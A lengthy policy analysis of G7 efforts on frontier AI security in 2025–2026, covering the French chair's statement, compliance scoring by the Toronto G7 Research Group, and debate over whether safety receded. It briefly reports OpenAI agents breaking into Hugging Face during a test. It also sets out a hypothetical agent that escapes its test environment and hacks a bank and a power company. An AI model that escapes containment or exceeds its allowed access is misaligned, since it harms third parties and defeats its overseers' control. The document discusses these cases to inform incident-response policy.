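The digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier models and the protection of minors. The United States would not join a joint statement on frontier model security, so France issued a chair's statement. 春夏冬 describes it using the Japanese government's provisional translation.

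It divides the risks into two groups. The first is risks from the models themselves, including cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious people, for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Loss of control was an important addition because the ministers' May declaration had mentioned only those kinds of misuse, but only France formally endorses the wording.

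In another sentence of the statement, only "the French G7 presidency" recognised that frontier models cross borders and that their risks are therefore inherently global. The claim is not radical, but it supports the case for international rules, which may be why it was not attributed to all the members.

The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of a model's development, before and after release, to identify, assess and reduce risks. The early stages matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. But the ministers discussed only what developers "could" do, and the statement does not require any particular test or safeguard.

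The statement says that the members need a coordinated and convergent approach to identifying and understanding risks and incidents, and to sharing information about them with one another. Jiji Press reported that the ministers also discussed how to report and respond quickly to cyberattacks involving advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk. Japan had a practical interest in this because AI misuse was thought to have contributed to a sharp rise in break-ins to Japanese companies' computers.

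The statement recommends that members use the existing work of the international network of AI testing institutes, the OECD, the Hiroshima Reporting Framework and standards bodies, with developers and independent experts cooperating voluntarily. Two of the three standards bodies it names, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, are European.

春夏冬 argues that this reliance on existing work suits Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process and would have to compete for influence over a new institution. Japan therefore had less reason than Canada to want a new board. Hisayuki Fujii, the Japanese minister, told the meeting that the process should respond quickly to new risks, and offered cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing.

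The statement mentions only one new body, a dedicated high-level group, and includes it only as an option. France had originally wanted the group to test frontier models. The group described in the statement would mainly connect the G7's existing tracks, especially when a serious, fast-moving incident affected several of them at once.

### Four channels and one incident

A footnote to the statement lists four existing G7 groups that could deal with a serious problem involving a frontier model. A hypothetical incident shows why France wanted to link them. In it, an American developer is testing an AI agent that can find software flaws. The agent escapes the test environment and uses an unknown flaw in a popular remote-access program to break into a French bank and a Canadian power company. The last column of the table shows what each group might learn on the first day.

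| Group | Who takes part | What it might know |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials who prepare the digital ministers' work | A developer has lost control of an agent |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | Someone is exploiting a flaw in remote-access software |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | An intruder has entered a French bank |
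| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministry officials | Two allies are under attack, possibly by a hostile state |

All four descriptions could be accurate, and each would lead to a different response. The cybersecurity agencies would tell companies to update the program. If they did not know an AI agent was responsible, they might consider the problem solved while the agent looked for another flaw. The bank's supervisors might look for a criminal gang. Diplomats who had not heard from the developer could blame the wrong country, which would be the most dangerous mistake.

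The developer's record of what the agent did would be the most useful evidence, because it would help the agencies find other victims and show the diplomats that no government had ordered the attack. Someone would also have to make sure that the developer had shut the agent down. A high-level group could get people from all four fields on one call within hours to agree who would do what.

The existing groups would still do most of the technical work. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) welcomed a list, negotiated by Germany and Italy, of the minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials", which is a record of the components in a system. A company with such a record can quickly check whether it uses a component that turns out to be dangerous. The record would help the power company if the flaw were in an AI system it had bought, but it probably wouldn't help with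 the remote-access program in the example.

There is a reasonable case against another group, since each government could connect its own ministries and speak to its allies through one person, and the leaders' sherpas already work across all the tracks. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would have to organise its ministries in advance to take part effectively in a high-level group, and a government that had done so might need the group less. But the sherpas deal with everything from trade to Ukraine and are not technical specialists. A short list of people who can answer the phone at night would be a simple improvement, whether or not the G7 called it a high-level group.

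Neither arrangement would help if the developer did not disclose the incident. The chair's statement does not require a company to report an incident to its government, or that government to warn the other six. In the example, the whole response depends on the United States sharing information that might embarrass one of its leading companies. The members could test whether it would do so by holding a joint exercise based on this kind of incident, without creating a new body.

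### The finance and foreign tracks

At Evian, the leaders asked finance officials to discuss AI but set no deadline. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) summarised the aim as better coordination between financial regulators, banks and technology companies.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) had already addressed some of this in a September 2025 statement, which encouraged governments to monitor the technology, work with companies and researchers, and deal early with the cyber risks of AI, including AI agents. The advice was sensible, but it came before the release of Mythos. Banks now need to know more urgently how fast they must repair a flaw once attackers have a model that can find and exploit it. The group could help by agreeing on a target repair time, and supervisors in every member country could then check whether banks meet it.

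The foreign ministers discussed AI in Paris in November. Their declaration warned that malicious actors could use it for cyberattacks and crime, and called for stronger security in how governments manage AI, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). If this was a joint text, as such declarations normally are, the United States accepted the warning three weeks after refusing a joint statement on frontier models. That would not be a change of policy, because it had already agreed to similar language about misuse in May.

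### The Paris Call

Macron also tried another approach, bringing together about 50 participants on 9 November, some by video, for a meeting that the French presidency presented as a continuation of the Evian lunch. It ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments, companies and civil society groups could sign individually, so no single country could block it.

The first signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) were the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google DeepMind and Meta, which had attended the lunch at Evian, were not on the initial list. Britain, Japan and the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their governments were not among the first signatories.

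The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format in a public repository. This would address one of the main obstacles to a stability board, because governments could finally compare similar tests.

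The other commitments are more specific than anything in the chair's statement. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
- create ways to interrupt a model's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

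Governments planned to open secure channels for employees to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Together the signatories agreed to improve early warnings and incident reports, and to study a possible mechanism for international cooperation.

If the American developer tried to hide the incident described above, one of its employees might use such a channel. But the channel would have to belong to a government that had signed, and American law would still determine whether the employee was protected.

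The Call has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In one of its strictest promises, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised. Where no such standards exist, a company can keep that promise without changing anything.

The Call's text shows how France worked around American resistance. It repeats, in nearly the same words, the sentence about inherently global risks that the October statement attributed to France alone. Canada and four other governments signed the Call, as did OpenAI and Anthropic.

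### The American position and the 2027 presidency

On the day Solomon spoke to his G7 counterparts, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reported. Trump had also attributed the growing calls for regulation to a conspiracy, according to Narcity.

The conspiracy claim is not a serious answer to incidents that the companies themselves have disclosed, but the United States has a practical reason to be wary of an international board. Most leading developers are American, so the board would place most of its demands on American companies, under rules that foreign governments helped to write. If China did not join, those companies might also face delays that their Chinese competitors did not.

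The other G7 members need this cooperation more than the United States does. The American government can ask developers for early access to their models and would often hear about an incident first. Britain has a strong testing institute, but most G7 countries depend on what American companies and officials decide to tell them. The United States would still benefit from prompt warnings when a model developed there caused damage abroad, which may be its allies' best argument for a high-level group.

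The American government has continued to discuss the risks of frontier models, including at the October and November meetings, but has been much less willing to accept joint commitments on them. A modest arrangement for exchanging warnings is therefore more likely to succeed than a board that approves models.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. Its plans for AI were still unclear in early December 2026. The high-level group is an option in a French chair's statement, which does not bind the United States, so the group could disappear without any member voting against it.

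Other countries have begun making their own arrangements. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October, when Solomon visited London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Under bilateral agreements like this, governments that trust each other can share test results without waiting for the rest of the G7.

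Britain will also hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to give AI a prominent place on the agenda, Libnanews reported. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. China's membership of the G20 would give a stability board much wider reach, but Britain would need both China and the United States to agree.

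## Whether G7 members keep their AI commitments

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded members on their summit promises every year since 1996. Members have averaged about 91 percent on the seven AI promises it has scored since 2018. But those seven are a small share of what the leaders promised, and a government can earn the top score for actions it would have taken without the G7.

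### How the Group scores a promise

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the rules. After a summit, analysts identify the commitments in the leaders' texts. A sentence counts as a commitment if it is precise enough to measure, concerns the future and binds the members themselves. "We will" normally qualifies, while "we welcome" does not.

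The Group then selects about 20 commitments to score. It looks for important ones that together reflect the summit's agenda. It can also favour commitments that members can carry out within a year and that are easy to find information about.

For each promise, the Group writes criteria for three scores:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance;
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress;
- −1 for no compliance, or for action against the promise.

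Volunteers, including students, collect public evidence of what each member did between one summit and the next. They prioritise governments' press releases, then material from international organisations and the major news media. If they find no evidence either way, the member gets −1. The Group publishes interim scores covering the period to late December and final scores shortly before the next summit.

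The Group averages the scores of the seven countries and the EU. To get a percentage, it adds 1 to the average, divides by 2 and multiplies by 100:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of 0 therefore becomes 50 percent. A summit would score 50 percent if every member only partly kept every promise, so the score is not the share of promises kept.

### A worked example from Apulia

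Separately from the labour ministers' action plan, the leaders at Apulia promised to try to make AI support inclusion and "equal opportunities" at work.

A member needed at least four "strong" actions to score +1. The Group's broad examples include funding research on how AI will change work, teaching children about AI, retraining workers and regulating AI to protect them. One to three strong actions scored 0, as did several weak ones, such as attending a meeting on the subject. A member that promoted AI at work without making it more inclusive would score −1.

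The table combines the final scores with those of Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report*.

| Member | Interim score, December 2024 | Final score, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 |
| France | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | 0 | +1 |
| Japan | +1 | +1 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 |
| United States | +1 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 |
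| Average | +0.75 | +0.88 |
| Percentage | 88% | 94% |

The eight interim scores add up to 6, for an average of 0.75. The Group converts this to a percentage by adding 1 and halving the result, which gives 87.5 percent, rounded to 88. In the final report, a one-point rise in Italy's score brings the total to 7, so the average is 0.875 and the percentage is 93.75, rounded to 94.

France received 0, but the three-point scale can give the same score to members whose efforts differ widely. The criteria count leading a summit on AI and work as a strong action, and France hosted the AI Action Summit, which covered jobs, in February 2025. If the analysts counted that summit, France may have been only one or two actions short of full marks, while a member that had just attended several meetings would also have received 0.

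The American +1 is more surprising. In January 2025, during the scoring period, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order telling the Labor Department to write principles for employers' use of AI. Cancelling a relevant policy can count as action against the promise under the Group's criteria, but the American score did not change.

Politics does affect the scores in other areas. Rudolph and MacKellar report that, across all 20 Apulia promises, the United States' score fell from 95 percent in the interim report to 75 percent in the final one, while every other member's score rose or stayed the same.

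### What the headline percentages cover

Kirton, who directs the Group, wrote just before the leaders met AI executives at Evian that members had a compliance rate of 74 percent on AI and quantum technology. Scott gives the same figure for a wider set of 22 promises on all digital subjects, the earliest of which date from 2000, long before the G7 made any commitments on AI.

The 74 percent average also doesn't fit Scott's other figures. The lowest score she gives for any summit is 72 percent, and three summits scored 94 percent or more. Even if every promise from the other summits had scored 72 percent, the average for all 22 promises would be above 76 percent. The 74 percent figure is best treated as approximate.

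Kirton's other figures, 91 percent for the digital promises of Kananaskis and 84 percent for the United States, are based on six promises. Only two of the six are about AI, one on investment in programmes to help small firms adopt it and one on its use in energy systems. Three others concern quantum technology, and one concerns gaps in digital access. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the final scores.

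The analysts scored each of the eight members on six commitments, giving 48 scores. Of these, 39 were +1, for full compliance, nine were 0, for partial compliance, and none was −1. Members complied fully in 81 percent of cases. The formula counts partial compliance as half, which raises the figure to 91 percent.

For AI alone, Kirton calculated average compliance of 92 percent in December 2025, using one commitment from each of four summits. Adding the Apulia commitment and the two from Kananaskis brings the total to seven and lowers the average to about 91 percent.

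| Figure | Subject | Promises scored |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | All digital subjects, since 2000 | 22 |
| 92% | AI, summits of 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023 | 4 |
| 94% | AI and equal opportunity at work, Apulia | 1 |
| 91% | Digital subjects, Kananaskis | 6 |
| 84% | The same six, United States only | 6 |
| 88% | The two on AI, Kananaskis | 2 |

On the two Kananaskis promises about AI, the United States scored 0 for small firms and +1 for energy, a combined score of 75 percent. The 0 is consistent with the American entry in the Montréal list, which gave no sum for small firms. Japan scored 0 on both promises.

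With so few promises, small differences between these percentages mean very little. If one more member had fully complied with the promise on small firms, the result for that promise would have risen by six percentage points.

### Promises that members would have kept anyway

At Kananaskis, G7 members promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. A government that already had such a programme could largely comply by continuing to fund it. Canada, France and Britain had plans to support small firms' use of AI, and all three scored +1. These scores are good evidence that the support existed, but they don't show that the G7 influenced it.

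In its manual, the Group asks for "conscious new or altered effort", but also says that a government that fulfils a promise by chance may count as compliant. A member that had already done everything a promise required before the summit can receive +1 for not undoing it. The Group also warns that governments often make the same promise in several places, so nobody can credit the G7 with the result without tracing how each decision was made.

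The Group defends the rule on earlier action by arguing that a government that could have backed away from a policy, but did not, has made a choice. This is reasonable when a policy is in danger. For example, a new finance minister looking for cuts might spare a programme that her prime minister had just promised to sustain. The argument is less convincing for AI adoption, which most G7 governments wanted to support anyway.

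Some of the evidence behind the scores is also only loosely related to the promise. One Kananaskis promise was to help women and disadvantaged communities gain skills for jobs in quantum technology, and Canada scored +1 on it. The first item van Nieuwstadt and Goheen list in Canada's favour is a grant of CAD 656,053 for a project to improve training and employment for women with episodic disabilities, which come and go. The project's description does not mention quantum technology.

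A better test of the G7's influence would compare members with similar countries outside the group. If South Korea and the Netherlands increased their support for small firms' use of AI just as quickly after June 2025, the Kananaskis promise probably made little difference. Researchers could also check whether budget papers or ministerial instructions cited the promise. The manual does not require such a link, but says it strengthens the evidence.

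The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, whose method the Group adapted, scored economic promises from the 1975 to 1989 summits. The average was about +0.3, which the Toronto formula would convert to 65 percent. Their result is a useful outside check on members' compliance, but it predates any G7 work on AI. Like the Toronto scores, it measures whether governments did what they promised, which is easier to establish than why.

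The grades might put some pressure on governments. At the Elmau summit in 2015, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told reporters that members had a compliance rate of about 80 percent, according to the University of Toronto, and that Germany's was 87 percent. A leader who quotes her grade in public has some reason to protect it, though a government can also do that by promising less.

### Whether vague promises are easier to keep

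Some of the AI promises the Group has scored would be very hard to break. In 2019 the leaders said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and members scored 100 percent. In 2021 the leaders said they would "aim to rally all partners" around their approach to AI, and members scored 94 percent.

The Group has tried to find out whether weak commitments raise its scores. In *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, Kirton (2026) sorted commitments by their verbs. He counted commitments as ambitious if members promised to do more than before, with verbs such as "adopt" or "build", but not if they used verbs such as "continue", "sustain" or "support". Among the 20 scored commitments from Kananaskis, the 12 ambitious ones averaged 78 percent at the interim stage, and Kirton gives 35 percent for the other eight.

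The second figure is misleading because Kirton had halved the scores of the weaker promises to penalise their lack of ambition, according to the manual. All 20 promises averaged 75 percent, so the eight weaker ones must have averaged about 70 before the halving. The remaining gap is small, but it is still evidence against the idea that weak wording produces high scores. The gap is larger for promises from the 1996 summit, where the ambitious ones scored 78 percent and the rest 60. On energy, the ambitious promises scored 86 percent and the others 81, while those with deadlines scored 88, according to G7 France: The Évian Summit, a collection of articles published for the 2026 meeting.

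However, a promise with a strong verb can still be vague. The Kananaskis promise to promote investment in quantum technology falls into the stronger group because "promote" counts as ambitious, but almost any grant would satisfy it, and all eight members scored +1.

The phrase "develop a roadmap" counts as weak, but the promise of a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, such as lithium, was among the most specific of the 20 commitments because it named a document and described what should be in it. It received the lowest final score, 31 percent. It is easier for an outsider to see that a promised document is missing than to show that a government has failed to "promote" something.

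Kirton's results therefore address a narrower question than whether vague promises are kept more often. To test that, the Group would need to rate how precisely each promise describes its intended result and compare compliance scores across those ratings.

### Which promises get a score

The G7 Research Group scored 20 of the 469 commitments made at Apulia, or about 4 percent, and 20 of the 148 made at Kananaskis, or about 14 percent. The G8 Research Group, as the team was called while Russia was a member, reported scoring 313 of 2,875 commitments between 1996 and 2011, with an average score of 75.5 percent.

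The Group openly says that it does not select commitments at random. It argues that a deliberate choice represents a summit better, which is a fair point for small samples. Kirton counted 25 commitments on AI at Apulia, so a random draw of 20 from the 469 would have had about a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

The Group's deliberate choice of commitments to score under-represented digital subjects. These accounted for nearly half the Kananaskis commitments, according to Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities*, but only six of the 20 that the Group scored. A preference for promises that members can keep within a year may also raise the average. Scoring missing evidence as −1 tends to lower it, especially for governments that publish little about their programmes.

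The most important gap for AI is that none of the seven scored commitments concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control over a model. The Hiroshima code of conduct does cover such risks, but it came out five months after the 2023 summit, so it could not be scored as a summit commitment. It is also addressed mainly to companies, and the Group grades governments. The Group's 91 percent score for AI therefore does not show whether developers tested their models for the ability to help with biological weapons, or whether governments made sure that they did.

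The next final report will cover the promises made at Evian. In their paragraph on frontier models, the leaders ask finance officials to "further discuss" AI and cybersecurity agencies to continue a dialogue. If the Group selects either request for scoring, members could earn high scores by holding a few meetings.

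## Whether frontier safety receded after 2023

The G7 leaders' AI texts from Apulia and Kananaskis mention none of the severe risks in the Hiroshima code. They largely fit the view of many observers that the G7 dropped frontier safety after 2023 and turned to growth and competitiveness. But other bodies continued some of the technical work, and in 2026 ministers again named several of the severe risks, mainly as security issues.

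*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus 2025) argues at length for the claim in its title. That claim is hard to test because people also use "safety" to refer to bias, privacy and job losses. A narrower version is that G7 members promised, wrote and did less about severe risks from frontier models after publishing the code in October 2023.

### What the commitment counts include

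The table's AI figures up to 2025 come from Kirton's December 2025 paper. The Evian figures and the totals for all subjects come from his later assessment, *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (2026).

| Summit | AI commitments | All commitments | AI share | AI commitments classed as concerning risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 315 | 7.6% | 21 |
| Hiroshima, May 2023 | 6 | 698 | 0.9% | No figure |
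| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | 469 | 5.3% | No figure |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 48 | 150 | 32% | 8 |
| Evian, 2026 | 10, all on minors' safety | 172 | 5.8% | No figure |

The Research Group's published counts differ slightly, mostly because its researchers count different things. For Charlevoix, Scott reports 23 AI commitments, which matches the number of entries in Kirton's list. For Apulia, she writes that AI made up over 85 percent of 33 technology commitments, or at least 29. Kirton lists 29 for the communiqué's whole section on AI, science and technology, so Scott probably counted all of them as AI commitments.

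The leaders' AI statement from Kananaskis has 47 commitments, and the chair's summary adds one. Including quantum technology brings the total to 70. Kirton's 36 percent for AI is 47 out of 130, which leaves out the chair's summary, while Bitter's 47 percent for digital subjects is 70 out of 148. Publications give the total for all subjects as 148, 149 or 150, but the difference hardly affects the shares.

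The 2023 count omits the code of conduct. All six commitments come from the leaders' May communiqué, and *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future* (Davies, 2024) dates the leaders' statement on the Hiroshima process to October. Scott acknowledges the same gap in her count of words. On its own, the table makes 2023 look like a quiet year for AI at the G7. Adding the October texts would change the count very little, because the code is mostly addressed to companies rather than governments.

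The summit counts also leave out ministers' texts, which can contain more commitments than the leaders' texts. Kirton found 31 AI commitments in the March 2024 declaration from Verona and Trento, six more than at Apulia. The counts also omit the Paris declaration of May 2026, which refers to severe risks.

The Evian figure depends on how the analyst classifies one paragraph of the leaders' growth statement. Kirton counted ten AI commitments, all on protecting minors, though some concern social media more than AI. He classed all 16 commitments in the growth statement as macroeconomics, although the paragraph makes three requests prompted by frontier models. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026), however, cites that paragraph in giving the leaders a B for cooperation on assessing AI risks. Counting the three requests as AI commitments would raise the Evian total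 to 13, or about 8 percent.

### How the denominator changes the result

Kirton concluded that Canada deliberately shifted the emphasis from AI's risks at Charlevoix to its rewards at Kananaskis. How large the shift appears depends on what is compared.

| Measure | Charlevoix | Kananaskis | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI commitments on risk | 21 | 8 | 62% |
| As a share of AI commitments | 88% | 17% | 81% |
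| As a share of all the summit's commitments | 6.7% | 5.3% | 20% |

The second row is the usual evidence for a retreat. It shows what leaders emphasised when they discussed AI, but the percentage would also fall if they retained all their commitments on risk and added many on adoption. The third row shows commitments on AI's risks as a share of all summit commitments. That share fell only slightly, partly because Kananaskis produced far fewer commitments in total than Charlevoix.

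The same effect exaggerates the growth of AI on the agenda. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt calculated that leaders made 68 percent fewer commitments at Kananaskis than at Apulia a year earlier. The number of AI commitments roughly doubled, but their share of the smaller total rose sixfold. Repetition also inflated the counts. The blueprint for small firms accounts for four of the 47 commitments in the Kananaskis statement, and the labour action plan for three of the 25 at Apulia.

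Kirton's category of risk is too broad for these percentages to measure frontier safety. Several of the Charlevoix promises, such as promoting the use of AI by small companies and involving women in its development, mention no danger. Kirton classed 21 of the 24 as concerning risk, so he must have included some of these. The eight promises from Kananaskis concern matters such as privacy, workers and natural resources, and none deals with weapons or loss of control.

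Comparing 2018 with 2025 also reveals little about what happened after 2023. The word "risk" appears in none of the six commitments from Hiroshima, five of the 25 from Apulia and none of the 47 in the Kananaskis statement.

Promises that bear directly on frontier models are a more useful measure. At Apulia, leaders promised to coordinate their AI institutes, build on the Seoul summit on AI safety and develop a label for companies that report under the code. At Kananaskis, the only clear example was a promise to raise awareness of the Reporting Framework, which Kirton did not class as concerning risk. At Evian, leaders made the three requests to officials. They made fewer of these promises in 2025 than in 2024, and somewhat more in 2026 than in 2025, but the numbers were tiny throughout.

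### Words used for AI, 2023 to 2026

The next table compares the main texts. The last one is a chair's statement that only France issued, and its entries follow 春夏冬's account.

| Text | Description of AI | Severe misuse | Loss of control | Testing | Safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct, October 2023 | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Mainly through models that copy themselves | By developers and independent outsiders | No |
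| Apulia communiqué, June 2024 (AI section) | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | No | No | No, only a pilot of company reporting | Yes |
| Kananaskis AI statement, June 2025 | "Secure, responsible, and trustworthy" | No | No | No | No |
| Paris ministers' declaration, May 2026 | "Secure, responsible and trustworthy" | Chemical, biological, radiological and cyber | No | Talks on comparing risk assessments | Yes, through their network |
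| Evian growth statement, June 2026 | No set phrase | No, only sharing information on cyber risks | No | No | No |
| Chair's statement, October 2026 | Title refers to "security" | Chemical, biological, radiological and cyber | Yes | Measures before and after release | Yes, through their network |

The G7's set phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, changed in 2025. Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the Kananaskis statement. "Safe" appears there only in the title of the 2024 labour plan. The ministers kept the new wording in the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) and again in Paris. Japan has continued to use the older phrase, and its minister repeated it at the online meeting of October 2026.

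However, the adjectives in a text are a poor guide to the risks it covers. The leaders at Apulia promised "safe" AI but named none of the severe risks in their AI section, while the ministers in Paris dropped the word "safe" and named four kinds of severe misuse.

*G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (Haeck, Djuric and Verhelst, 2025), a Politico report from Kananaskis, said that leaders had avoided strong language on managing AI's risks. The reporters had seen a draft that mentioned the code of conduct only once, and the final text supports their account. They contrasted this with an earlier leaders' statement that recognised "the need to manage risks", which they dated to May 2023. The phrase comes from the statement of 30 October 2023, in which the leaders welcomed the code.

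Much of the apparent retreat after 2023 comes from comparing summit statements with the October code, a technical document for developers. The leaders' own texts have never contained a list of dangers like the one in the code. In their May communiqué, issued before the code, the leaders spoke only of "trustworthy" AI and included safety in a general list of values for digital technology, according to Biometric Update's *G7 ambivalent about generative AI*.

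This does not excuse the omission of biological weapons from the Kananaskis text, which deals only with AI and, at about 1,800 words, had room for a sentence on them. In 2025 the leaders also left out the institutes that test for such risks, which they had mentioned in 2024.

The British government's summaries also show a change of emphasis. It listed the subject of the *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) from Montréal as "AI for growth". Less than six months later, it put "AI safety" first in its list for the Paris declaration.

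### How the safety institutes were renamed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, shortly after the Paris AI Action Summit. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. According to Kraus, this reversed a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

A few months later the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the additional task of protecting American technology from burdensome regulation by foreign governments. This was a larger change than Britain's, because it gave a testing body a role in trade disputes. If the centre finds a serious fault in an American model, it might now have to consider whether foreign regulators would use the finding against the company.

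The international network also changed its name. The United States announced it in autumn 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with members including Australia, France and the EU. By May 2026 the G7 ministers were calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The new names don't prove that governments stopped working on severe risks. Britain dropped the part of "safety" least related to those risks, so its institute could have become more focused on frontier models. In August 2025, after both national institutes had changed their names, Kraus noted that several institutes were still working together on tests for AI threats, but he regarded such cooperation as increasingly exceptional.

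### Work that continued outside the summits

The G7's own work on frontier safety could not decline much after 2023, because the members had done little beyond writing the code and had no joint testing programme. The G7 Research Group described the binding language of the 2023 framework as relatively weak.

Their main practical project, the Reporting Framework, continued to grow in 2025 and 2026. More governments also came to support the Hiroshima process, whose Friends Group had 70 members by August 2026, counting the EU as one, according to 春夏冬. A supporting group had 52 companies and organisations by October.

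Some of this growth is weak evidence of work on frontier safety, because a country can join the Friends Group without testing any models. The questionnaire also did not cover the worst risks until version 2.0 appeared in May 2026.

Other work did not depend on the leaders. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reported that Canada and Britain agreed a partnership between their institutes around the time of the Kananaskis summit. In October 2025, HM Treasury (2025) published the G7 cyber experts' statement on AI and the security of finance.

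### Explanations for the shift

The most common explanation for frontier safety receding is Donald Trump's return to office. Joe Biden's White House had done much to shape the Hiroshima code. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises American companies had made to the administration, according to Kraus.

Kraus adds that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The Hiroshima code deals with misinformation and climate change as well as weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". If administration officials associated "safety" with those subjects, other G7 members had good reason to leave the word out of a text that needed American consent.

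This explains the change of vocabulary well, but not why the leaders had already left severe risks out of their AI section at Apulia, when Biden was still president. Trump had also accepted the Charlevoix commitments in 2018, and his government agreed to name weapons and cyberattacks in Paris in 2026.

The G7 leaders' summit at Kananaskis in June 2025 gave adoption similar prominence to the Paris summit four months earlier. Paris may have set an example, but it is more likely that the same commercial pressures affected both meetings, because the United States and Britain, both G7 members, had refused to sign the Paris declaration.

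France had changed its position before Trump's election. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it was working with Germany and Italy to oppose binding rules for them. By then Mistral AI had become France's leading developer. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus argues that industry lobbying and the fear of falling behind help explain the wider change.

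Another possibility is that leaders no longer needed to discuss technical risks because specialists had taken over. This is convincing for 2024, because testing a model for biological knowledge is work for an institute, and the Apulia leaders asked the institutes to cooperate. It is less convincing for 2025, when leaders could have welcomed the new network of institutes in one sentence but did not. The network also includes countries outside the G7, so its work does not automatically count as the G7's.

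The Hiroshima process had also become routine. Once the OECD was running the questionnaire, leaders had less reason to return to the code every year. They still used the process at Kananaskis, but mainly to increase small firms' confidence in AI. Because the purpose of the process can change while its name stays the same, the number of references to Hiroshima is not a good measure of the G7's attention to frontier safety.

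Finally, governments may respond mainly to surprises. The release of ChatGPT preceded the Hiroshima process, and Anthropic's Mythos preceded the discussions at Evian. Kirton wrote that Mythos and the American restrictions on access had forced G7 leaders to reconsider their interests in AI regulation.

More capable models do not always make leaders pay more attention to safety. Shamir and Khullar thought rapid progress might explain the retreat of 2025, because countries were competing to profit from that progress. Shortly before Kananaskis, Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4 in its second-highest safety class after unexpected gains in capability, but leaders did not respond to that warning in their statement. Mythos was different because it revealed weaknesses in the members' own computer systems, and the June restrictions could cut them off from a tool for repairing those weaknesses.

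Mythos cannot fully explain what happened in 2026 either. When France presented its digital priorities in February, two months before Anthropic released the model to selected organisations, it was already planning to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Mythos probably made agreement easier by giving every government a practical reason to care about those risks.

Different explanations fit different years. Specialisation and routine fit the leaders' silence on severe risks in 2024. American politics and commercial competition better explain the new vocabulary and the emphasis on adoption in 2025. France's agenda and the shock of Mythos best explain the renewed attention to severe risks in 2026.

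### Whether safety receded or moved

The case that safety receded is strongest for June to December 2025. The leaders issued a statement on AI that did not mention severe misuse, and the Montréal ministers described their priorities as "economic competitiveness and prosperity". Kraus found the same change elsewhere. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law, and technology companies let a pledge to protect elections from AI expire without replacing it.

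Leaders also passed over joint research on dangerous capabilities, coordinated disclosure by AI companies and intelligence sharing about AI-enabled attacks, all of which Shamir and Khullar suggested. None of these measures would have required a member to adopt a new law or slow down its industry. The AI statement contained 47 commitments, so a lack of space or time is unlikely to explain their absence.

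The argument that frontier safety work moved elsewhere rather than receded relies on what the OECD, the institutes and the cyber experts did. These bodies have more technical knowledge than leaders and can work all year. Anyone who read only the summit statements would miss almost all of their work.

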